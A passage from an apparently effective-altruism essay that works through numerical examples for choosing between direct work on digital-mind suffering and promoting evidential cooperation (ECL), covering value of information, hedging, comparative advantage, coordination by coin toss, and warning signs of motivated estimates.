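With so many uncertain inputs, our person will often find that neither option is clearly better, but the choice can still matter. At *q* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, both options score 3. If she learned that B cares about digital minds, direct work would score 6. If she learned that B doesn't, direct work would score 2, and she would choose the other option, which would still score 3. Finding out before choosing would therefore raise her expected score to 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.75. If an answer were available, it would be worth spending up to a fifth of her career to get it. Partial evidence is worth less, but a few months of research may well be worthwhile before she commits decades to either option.

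She can also look for work that serves both aims. Suppose research on preventing conflict between AIs would achieve 60% of what each option achieves separately. It would score 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, against 3 for either option alone. It is also a good hedge, because if *q* turns out to be zero and promotion is only half as effective as she thought, it scores 2.1, against 2 for direct work and 1.5 for promotion. But work that contributes only a little to each aim isn't enough. When the two options tie, combined work beats them only if its two percentages add up to more than 100.

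If no such project is available, comparative advantage may break the tie. Suppose our person could score 3 in either role, while a colleague who runs campaigns for farmed animals could score 3 in direct work on suffering but only 1 in promoting ECL. They score 6 between them if our person promotes ECL and her colleague does direct work, but only 4 if they swap roles, which gives her a reason to promote ECL.

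CLR's post recommends this kind of coordination on a larger scale. People interested in ECL would meet, rank one another by their advantages in different kinds of work, and agree on who does what. FRI, CLR's predecessor, describes a minimal version of ECL as "all-out" ordinary cooperation with value systems we know well, especially those whose supporters are sympathetic to the idea. Our person can therefore break a tie by asking people who hold such values which of the two options they would rather she chose.

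When many people face the same near tie, they should usually divide themselves between the options. Suppose there are ten of them, and the first person to work on either option adds 3 points while each further person adds 10% less than the one before. Together they add about 19.5 points if they all choose the same option, and about 24.6 if five choose each. It is generally better for each person to specialise than to split her week, because both kinds of work take years to learn.

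But suppose these similar people can't talk to one another. If our person always settles ties in favour of direct work, this is evidence that the others do too, and then nobody promotes ECL. She can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide. If all ten do so independently, they can expect to add about 24.1 points, nearly as many as with a perfect split. She can use unequal odds if the options are close but not equal, or if one already has many more people working on it.

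### Signs that the numbers are bent

The same uncertainty makes it easy to reach a conclusion one already favoured. Suppose one person sets *q* at 0.35, *c* at 0 and the increase in the chance of AI cooperation at two percentage points, while another sets them at 0.15, 1 and four points. None of these figures looks extreme, but direct work wins by 3.4 to 2 with the first set, and promotion wins by 4 to 2.2 with the second. If all of our person's guesses favour the option she preferred at the start, she should suspect that her preference influenced them.

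Treating the options unevenly is another warning sign. She may discount promoting ECL for the chance that it fails but assume that direct work will succeed. She may score direct work as if it meant preventing wars between AIs, which nearly everyone would welcome, and then spend her career trying to reduce the suffering of subroutines. Or she may count the good that correlated agents do elsewhere when she evaluates promoting ECL, but not when she evaluates direct work.

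CLR's post lists differences between cooperators that can influence their judgement without their noticing. Someone who has invested a lot in one cause has more to lose by changing course. People whose priorities conflict with others' may think about cooperation more often, and so may be quicker to make large changes for its sake. Supporters of minority values may be drawn towards whatever has high status in their community, while contrarians may avoid it. So someone who has spent ten years working for digital minds has a motive to set *q* high, and someone who has just joined an AI laboratory has a motive to exaggerate her influence on AIs.

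One precaution is to ask other people for the figures that concern them. People with a narrow moral circle are better judges of what others like them would include, and people who care mainly about art can say what they would lose. Our person should also write down her estimates before she calculates the thresholds. If she raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.3 after finding that the options tie at 0.25, without having learned anything new about B, the change reflects what she wants to do.
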